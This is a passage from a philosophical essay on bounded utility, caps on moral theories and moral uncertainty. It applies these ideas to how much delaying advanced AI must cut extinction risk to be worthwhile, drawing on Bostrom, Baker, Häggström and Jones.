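| Pairwise judgements | 167 | 1,667 | Upside |

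In the top row, the theory with only an upper limit determines the result, because a 10 percent chance of an outcome worth −10,000 outweighs the rest of the calculation. Setting the good ends of the scales equal therefore doesn't stop one theory from overwhelming the others.

The pairwise method compares two theories at a time. The theory with no limits and the theory with only an upper limit both add up suffering without limit, so the worst future is plausibly equally bad on both. The best future is plausibly equally good on the theory with only an upper limit and the theory with both limits, since any reason for setting the upper limit at a particular level applies to both. Given these two judgements, the best future is worth 10,000 on the theory with no limits and 1 on the other two.

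Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that, on the most plausible methods of comparison, the difference between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones, which a cap would rule out. But they reach this conclusion partly by asking what the theories have in common, and someone could accept all of their comparisons and still refuse to base decisions on the larger difference. That disagreement would be about how to make decisions, so comparing the theories more carefully would not resolve it.

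### Who sets the level, and what counts as one theory

In the earlier case with credences of 99 percent and 1 percent, clipping the unbounded theory's future ratio at 100 gives an effective ratio of 10.9. A cap of 1,000 gives 19.9, a cap of a million gives about 10,010, and a cap of 10¹² gives about 10¹⁰. The result therefore depends largely on the choice of cap. Neither theory implies a particular cap, because the total view implies no limit and the bounded theory concerns the value of outcomes, not the weight other theories should get.

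One could forbid any theory from counting for more than the theory one finds most credible. The effective ratio would then be 10. But this gives special authority to a favourite theory, and Greaves and Ord object to acting on one's favourite theory because which theory that is depends on how one divides theories up. Someone with a 40 percent credence in the total view and a 60 percent credence in bounded views would favour the total view if they counted several bounded views separately, and a bounded view if they grouped them together.

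The effect of a cap also depends on what counts as a single decision. If the cap applies separately to each decision, a programme worth 10²⁰ S can count for up to 100 S as one decision, but up to 100,000 S when split into a thousand smaller ones.

Capping a theory that values both present and future people can also remove nearly all of its support for present people, even though that support was not what seemed fanatical. The total view, for example, values a gain of S to people alive now as much as any bounded theory does. If clipping applies to its whole value, a further gain to present people adds nothing once the future is secure. Scaling reduces the same gain to 10⁻¹⁸ S.

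Capping only the value of future people would be more natural, but it requires dividing the theory's value into two parts. On the total view, a life counts the same whenever it occurs, so there is no such division. Counting present welfare in full and future welfare only up to 100 S is a recognisable moral position, but it is hard to see why it should represent the total view.

A cap treats the same balance of considerations differently depending on whether it occurs inside one theory or is spread across two. Suppose one person is certain of a pluralist theory that gives 99 percent of its weight to the bounded value and 1 percent to the unbounded value. Another person has a 99 percent credence in the bounded theory and a 1 percent credence in the unbounded one. Without a cap, both have an effective ratio of 10¹⁸ and make the same choices. With clipping at 100, the pluralist's ratio is 100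 and the uncertain person's is 10.9.

### A claim about value or a rule for deciding

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord treat fanaticism as a general problem for decision theory and expect that the best solution for ordinary uncertainty will also work for uncertainty between moral theories. Baker doubts this. In an ordinary gamble, a person with a bounded utility function can avoid fanaticism because the bound applies to every possible outcome. But under moral uncertainty, each theory has its own value function, and the total view's is unbounded.

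Baker points out that a theory resembling the total view but with a cap is a rival to the total view. If the cap is a claim about value, the capped theory gets some of our credence and the rest stays with the uncapped total view. If that remainder is 1 percent, the effective ratio is again 10¹⁸.

An ambitious defender could argue that unbounded theories cannot be true. On this view, saying that a theory has a certain value function means that it is fitting for people to adopt that function as their own utility function. Since the axioms of rational choice require bounded utility, no unbounded theory could be correct. Baker replies that it seems permissible to value each extra day of happy life as much as the last, without limit. Even someone who finds the axioms persuasive cannot be certain that this is irrational, and any remaining doubt leaves some probability that an unbounded theory is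 true.

Ignoring hypotheses one knows to be false also fails to exclude high-stakes theories, though it may work for a mugger who claims godlike powers. Baker argues that nobody knows that the total view is false, or that every amplified version of other theories is false. If a theory became fanatical at exactly k times the ordinary stakes, anyone who rejected it for that reason could easily have made the same judgement about a theory just below k, which is not fanatical. Their belief would therefore be too unreliable to count as knowledge.

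The cap could instead be part of the decision rule. Baker considers a rule that passes each theory's choiceworthiness through a bounded function before averaging, a smooth form of clipping. In the example, a moderate theory with 99.999 percent credence assigns 10 to one option and 5 to another. A fanatical theory with the remaining 0.001 percent assigns them 5 and 1,000,000. Without the function, the fanatical theory's preferred option wins by about 15 to 10. With a function that levels off at 100, the moderate theory's preferred option wins by about 10 to 5.

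Baker finds this a neat solution but has two objections. Suppose one theory has a credence of 49 percent and its rival has 51 percent. The first option is worth 100,000 on the first theory and nothing on the rival, while the second is worth 10,000 on the rival and nothing on the first theory. The expected values are 49,000 and 5,100, which strongly favour the first option. The function turns both large numbers into about 100, so the second option comes out ahead by 51 to 49. A higher cap would correct this case, but similar cases would arise with larger numbers, and a higher cap offers less protection against swamping.

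The other objection is that someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether to use a capped rule, and how high to set the cap. If they are 99 percent confident in clipping at 100 and give the uncapped rule 1 percent, averaging the two rules as they averaged the theories gives an effective ratio of about 10¹⁶. Another layer of 1 percent doubt would reduce it to 10¹⁴, and it would take ten such layers in all to bring 10²⁰ down to 1. Baker notes that there is no accepted way to average decision rules, so this calculation does not establish what to do, but it does suggest that a cap protects people alive now only if one stops averaging at some point.

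Baker describes a position that would justify stopping. On this view, people ought to hedge when they are unsure about morality, but they ought to follow the correct decision theory even if they are unsure which one it is. The position needs a reason for treating the two kinds of uncertainty differently, because someone who extended the same view to morality would act on the correct moral theory and have no use for a cap. Baker leaves that reason to future work. Rival remedies, such as variance normalisation or bargaining between imaginary delegates allotted in proportion to one's credence in each theory, are also decision rules, so they too need a reason why someone unsure that they are right should follow them.

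## AI delay against extinction risk under each kind of bound

Most of the limits discussed so far, including a cap on how much a moral theory can count, affect k, the value of all future people as a multiple of S. S is the welfare that people alive now would gain if advanced AI succeeded. k determines how much a year's delay in launching must reduce extinction risk to be worthwhile. Bostrom's 2026 paper considers the case in which k is zero, since it counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves the impersonal perspective, which includes future generations, for later work.

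### Bostrom's calculation for people alive now

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left to live on average. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which makes life expectancy about 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability x, it still raises the life expectancy of people alive now whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

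The threshold is so high because the life people could expect if AI goes well is 35 times as long as the life they would risk. If AI added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the threshold under his formula would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

Since safety research can lower the risk, Bostrom also calculates the best time to launch. He assumes that the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year, and that until the launch each person has a one-in-40 chance of dying each year. If the risk falls by a fifth each year, the best wait is about five weeks for an initial risk of 10 percent and about seven years for an initial risk of 50 percent. In a fuller version, safety research speeds up once the system exists and researchers can study it directly, then slows down as they run out of tractable problems. In that case, it is often best to build the system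 quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, because a real pause could drive development underground or become permanent.

Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once, so some of his versions use a concave function of the length of a person's life. Utility is proportional to years of life raised to the power 0.74, a typical value in health economics. A 1,400-year life is then worth about 14 times as much as a 40-year life, instead of 35 times, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to 93 percent. The curvature matters more if one also discounts future years at 3 percent and assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, in which case it lowers the highest acceptable risk from 72 to 61 percent.

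That function has no upper limit. Bostrom also tries an exponential function that does have one, and finds broadly similar launch dates. The limit makes little difference because it is so high. The curve levels off at about 250 years of discounted, quality-adjusted life, while a successful launch yields about 65, so the curve bends only slightly over that range.

Bostrom rejects a much lower cap, the "full cup" stance, on which years beyond about seventy add little value. Under that cap, an early launch would make young people risk valuable years to gain years of little value, so the best delay would be significantly longer. Bostrom thinks the stance confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He notes that even today, more than two thirds of the hospital patients over 80 in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

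### What a year of waiting has to achieve

For short delays, the mortality figure matters more than the curvature of the value function. A one-in-40 chance of dying each year is 2.5 percent, but the 62 million deaths a year in Bostrom's count are only 0.76 percent of some 8.2 billion people. The actual rate is lower because about half of the people alive are under 31, and most of them will die decades from now. If we put 0.76 percent into his formula, the five-week wait becomes more than five years. The 0.76 percent rate is more accurate for a delay of a year or two, and the 2.5 percent rate is more accurate for a delay of several decades.

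None of the authors discussed here uses the following model, which is only a simple way to compare bounds. Extinction has a value of zero. A successful launch gives S to people alive now and kS to future people. A year's delay costs people alive now a share m of S, which is 0.76 percent if those who die that year lose an average share and nobody else loses anything. It costs future people nothing, because their whole future simply starts a year later. It also lowers the probability of extinction from p to p − Δ. Launching now has an expected value of (1 − p)(1 + k)S, and waiting has (1 − p + Δ)(1 + k − m)S. The two are equal when

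Δ = (1 − p)m / (1 + k − m), or roughly (1 − p)m / (1 + k).

The table gives the results for p = 10 percent. The last column gives the wait that maximises expected value if the risk falls by a fifth every year.

| k | Break-even cut in risk, in percentage points | As a probability | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 1 in 150 | 5 years |
| 1 | 0.34 | 1 in 290 | 8 years |
| 10 | 0.06 | 1 in 1,600 | 16 years |
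| 100 | 0.007 | 1 in 15,000 | 26 years |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 1 in 150,000 | 37 years |

With Bostrom's mortality of 2.5 percent, the break-even cut for k = 0 would be about 2.2 points. The longest waits in the table are a few years too long, because the death rate of people alive now will rise as they age.

Each tenfold increase in k adds only about ten years to the optimal delay, because that is how long the risk takes to fall by a factor of ten. k matters more when safety research has slowed down. Suppose the risk has fallen to 2 percent and another year would cut it by only 0.02 percentage points. Someone who gives future people no weight should then launch, while someone with a k above about 36 should keep waiting.

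People also differ in how much they lose from a year's delay. A healthy 20-year-old with a 0.07 percent chance of dying this year, who cares only about their own survival, needs the delay to cut extinction risk by about 0.06 percentage points, and so should be as cautious as an average person whose k is 10. Someone with a 5 percent chance of dying this year needs a cut of 4.5 points. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer earlier launches, and that giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay.

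Amodei does not estimate how much his "extra year or two" would reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his condition that developers use the time to advance alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In his follow-up essay, he argues that the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, so the length of the delay alone does not determine Δ.

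If p is 10 percent, a two-year delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least about 1.4 percentage points when k is zero, or 4.5 points with Bostrom's mortality. If the delay halved the risk, it would be worthwhile even to someone who gave future people no weight, so that person and a totalist would both favor it.

If the risk were already small, whether a delay is worthwhile would depend on k. At a risk of 1 percent, a two-year delay would have to cut the risk by 1.5 percentage points when k is zero, which is impossible. When k is 10, cutting the risk by a seventh is enough. If the 14-day waiting period that Häggström finds inadequate delayed everything by 14 days, it would need an absolute cut in risk of 1 in 3,800 when k is zero and p is 10 percent, and 1 in 390,000 when k is 100.

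### What the ceiling covers

A low ceiling on value does not necessarily produce a low k. Suppose that, on the total view, future people's welfare is 9S, so everyone's welfare adds up to T = 10S, and that there is a ceiling of S. The ceiling's effect on people alive now depends on what it applies to.

If the bound applies only to future people, and people alive now count in full, k falls from 9 to about 1. The break-even cut rises from 0.068 points on the total view to 0.34 points. People who hope a bound will protect the present generation usually have this kind in mind.

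Ng's rule has no such effect. A death during the year of waiting shortens a life but doesn't change how many people ever live. The rule's population factor therefore multiplies both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction, so it cancels out. The break-even cut is the same as on the total view, wherever the curve levels off. The earlier comparison, in which a ceiling near 14 billion average lives made the future worth less than twice the present population, treated the present population as the only one that ever lived. In a long history, Ng's rule reduces the value of an extra year for someone alive today and the value of the future by the same factor.

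This result assumes that extinction has a value of zero. If past people count too, the loss from extinction is only the difference between average welfare with the future included and average welfare up to now. If people in a very large future are twice as well off as people in the past, that difference is half of the average with the future included, and a delay must reduce extinction risk by twice as much to break even as it must on the total view.

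Under bounded utility, a single concave function v applies to everyone's combined welfare. The year's delay removes a small amount of welfare from the top of the curve, where it is flattest, and lowers value by about v′(T) × mS. Extinction removes all welfare and lowers value by v(T). The slope of a concave curve that starts at zero is never greater than its average slope up to that point, so v′(T) is at most v(T)/T. Compared with survival, the losses of people alive now therefore count for no more than they do on the total view, and usually for less. The table shows how many times less for three curves.

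| Total welfare T, as a multiple of B | ln(1 + T/B) | T/(T + B) | 1 − e^(−T/B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 11 | 2,200 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 101 | 3 × 10⁴¹ |

If the value function has a cap and the future reaches it, the losses of people alive now don't reduce total value, so any reduction in extinction risk justifies any delay that still lets the future reach the cap. The Saturation View can have a similar effect, because if the future contains plenty of experiences like ours, extra years for us add little value, while extinction would prevent the whole varied world from existing.

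The remaining possibility is a cap on a moral theory. Suppose someone has equal credence in a person-affecting theory and in a theory about future people that can count for at most C times S. The credences cancel, so k is C, as it would be if a ceiling of C times S applied only to future people. If the credences are unequal, k is C multiplied by the ratio of the credence in the capped theory to the credence in the person-affecting theory. With a C of 100 and 1 percent credence in the capped theory, k is about 1.

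| What the ceiling of S applies to | Break-even cut, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing (total view) | 0.068 |
| Future people only | 0.34 |
| The population factor in Ng's rule | 0.068 |
| Everyone's welfare, with v = T/(T + B) | 0.006 |
| Everyone's welfare, with v = 1 − e^(−T/B) | 0.00003 |
| A theory about future people, held at equal credence | 0.34 |

With the same ceiling and the same future, the results differ by a factor of about 11,000. Only the rules that treat people alive now separately from everyone else restore any of their weight. But the total view and the bounded views that replace it are impartial between present and future people, so treating them separately needs its own justification, such as a special concern for one's contemporaries or uncertainty between theories.

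### How high the ceiling can be

Even a ceiling that applies only to future people has to be low to make much difference. Eight billion people with 1,400 years each have about 1.1 × 10¹³ years of life ahead, which is a reasonable measure of S if all good years count equally. The next table applies ceilings from earlier sections to future people only, assuming that the future reaches each ceiling. The solar-system utopia is assumed to have a hundred billion people at a time, living as well as people alive now would after a successful launch. Lives are assumed to last 70 years where a view does not specify their length.

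| Source of the ceiling | Years of life | k | Break-even cut at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng's rule, with ten billion lives at half the limit | 10¹² | 0.09 | 1 in 160 |
| Solar-system utopia for 1,000 years | 10¹⁴ | 9 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Ng-type rule at the lowest limit Spears and Stefánsson's calibration allows | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 15 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Saturation View with 10²⁴ one-second experiences | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 2,800 | 1 in 410,000 |
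| Solar-system utopia for a million years | 10¹⁷ | 9,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Solar-system utopia for five billion years | 5 × 10²⁰ | 45 million | 1 in 6.5 billion |

The million-year figure is an assumption, and it is much shorter than the five billion years MacAskill had in mind. Even with the shorter figure, a cut in extinction risk of roughly one in a million would make up for a year's delay. Nobody can estimate the effect of safety research that precisely, so in practice someone with this ceiling would act like a totalist and wait for any noticeable improvement in safety.

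If the utopia had to end on a fixed date, a one-year delay would also shorten it by a year. That would lose another 100 billion years of life, slightly more than the 85 billion lost to deaths during the delay, so the break-even cuts in the utopia rows would roughly double.

To keep k below 3, the ceiling must be at most about 3 × 10¹³ years of life. This implies that after three centuries of a flourishing solar system, thousands more such centuries would add almost no value. Few people would accept this unless they already wanted a reason to give the present more weight.

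### What people alive now want for the future

One reason for a low ceiling on acceptable risk doesn't depend on how good the future would be. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts the wellbeing of people alive now but almost none of their other preferences, and so leaves out Häggström's own concern for future generations. He also thinks the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent risk of death in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches such an AI.

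The consent requirement limits who may make the decision, whatever the expected values are. But we can express the point about preferences as a value of k. If people alive now regard the end of humanity as a loss as great as losing their own stake, then k is 1, and this doesn't assume that creating future people is good in itself. The ceiling then depends on how much living people care about what comes after them.

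How much people care about future generations is hard to measure. Birth rates are falling in most of the world, and governments spend far more on services for current citizens than on preventing climate change. But governments also make climate plans decades ahead and expect to store nuclear waste for centuries. A person who gives future people little weight may still care a great deal about whether there are any. This evidence suggests that k is above zero, but it would be hard to interpret any of it as showing that k is in the thousands.

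### Survival or a better future

A bound also affects the choice between preventing extinction and improving the future that follows. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) discusses Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. In one of the paper's examples, a strong world government would lower the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to zero, but would permanently make the future 5 percent less valuable through authoritarian control and a loss of diversity. Under Maxipok, the world government is the better choice, although 95 percent of the value for certain is worse than a 99 percent chance of all of it.

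With a bound, Maxipok can be right about a similar case. Suppose the world government lowers total welfare, T, by 5 percent but avoids a 1 percent risk of losing everything, and value is T/(T + B). If T would otherwise be ten times B, the welfare loss lowers value by only about 0.5 percent, so the world government is better. This holds as long as T is more than about four times B. A bound on everyone's welfare makes both future improvements and gains to people alive now less important compared with survival, because both are small changes near the top of the curve.

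*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects this argument for Maxipok. For the argument to work, the bound would have to lie within a fairly narrow range. It must be low enough that most futures in which humanity survives come close to it, but high enough that the present world does not, since otherwise avoiding extinction would add little value. The essay also notes that different groups may control different parts of space. If some of them produce suffering, the value of the future could lie anywhere from somewhat good to extremely bad, and survival alone would not bring it near the bound. It adds that there is probably no limit to how bad a future can be, which can make survival a bad bet, as the discussion of bounds on suffering showed.

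A ceiling that covers everyone and lies well below S falls outside that range after a successful launch. The gains to people alive now then bring the world's value most of the way to the ceiling, so preventing a later extinction adds little value.

### Bounded utility from consumption

Economists usually bound only the benefit a person gets from consuming more. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI system that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a constant annual risk of extinction, and society decides how long to run it. The best time to stop is when v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of current consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

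Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person, so their ratio, v(c), is now about 6. With growth of 10 percent and a risk of 1 percent, society should run the system until v(c) reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption declines. Utility is logarithmic and unbounded when γ is 1, and bounded above when γ is greater than 1. Utility in the table is scaled so that its current value is 6.

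| γ | Upper limit on utility | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 7 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the annual risk were 2 percent, society should stop when v(c) reaches 5. Since v(c) is already 6, society should not use the system at all for any of the three values of γ. Jones stresses that he made up the annual risks to illustrate the trade-off.

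If utility is bounded, even infinite consumption adds little to it. For γ = 2, infinite consumption would raise utility from 6 to 7, which would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most one in seven. For γ = 3, the maximum would be one in 13. Poorer people would accept more risk because they are further from the bound. For γ = 2, someone with half the average American's consumption would accept even the 2 percent annual risk until their consumption had risen by about 70 percent.

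A commenter on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* points out that the most cautious results depend on strong assumptions. The smallest acceptable risk in one of Jones's tables, about 2 percent, requires that AI raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, that extra wealth become less valuable very quickly as people get richer, and that AI do nothing to reduce mortality. In the commenter's summary, people who care little about wonderful futures won't accept much risk to reach them.

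Population size cancels out of Jones's condition. In his model, everyone who will ever live both receives the higher consumption and stands to lose everything if the world ends, so increasing their number multiplies the gain and the loss by the same factor. With delay, however, most of the loss falls on the people who die while waiting, and the benefit of survival goes mainly to people who do not yet exist. Jones's results therefore don't help determine k.

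The bound on utility from consumption in Jones's model limits the extinction risk worth taking for greater wealth, but not for longer lives. If a life's value is its annual utility multiplied by its length, doubling life expectancy doubles the value, however sharply the benefit of consumption levels off. Without discounting, doubling life expectancy would be worth a one-off extinction risk of up to 50 percent, compared with 14 percent for infinite consumption when γ is 2. Jones treats lower mortality as the key exception to his caution because it is "in the same units" as existential risk. Bostrom's 1,400-year lives are an extreme case of this exception.
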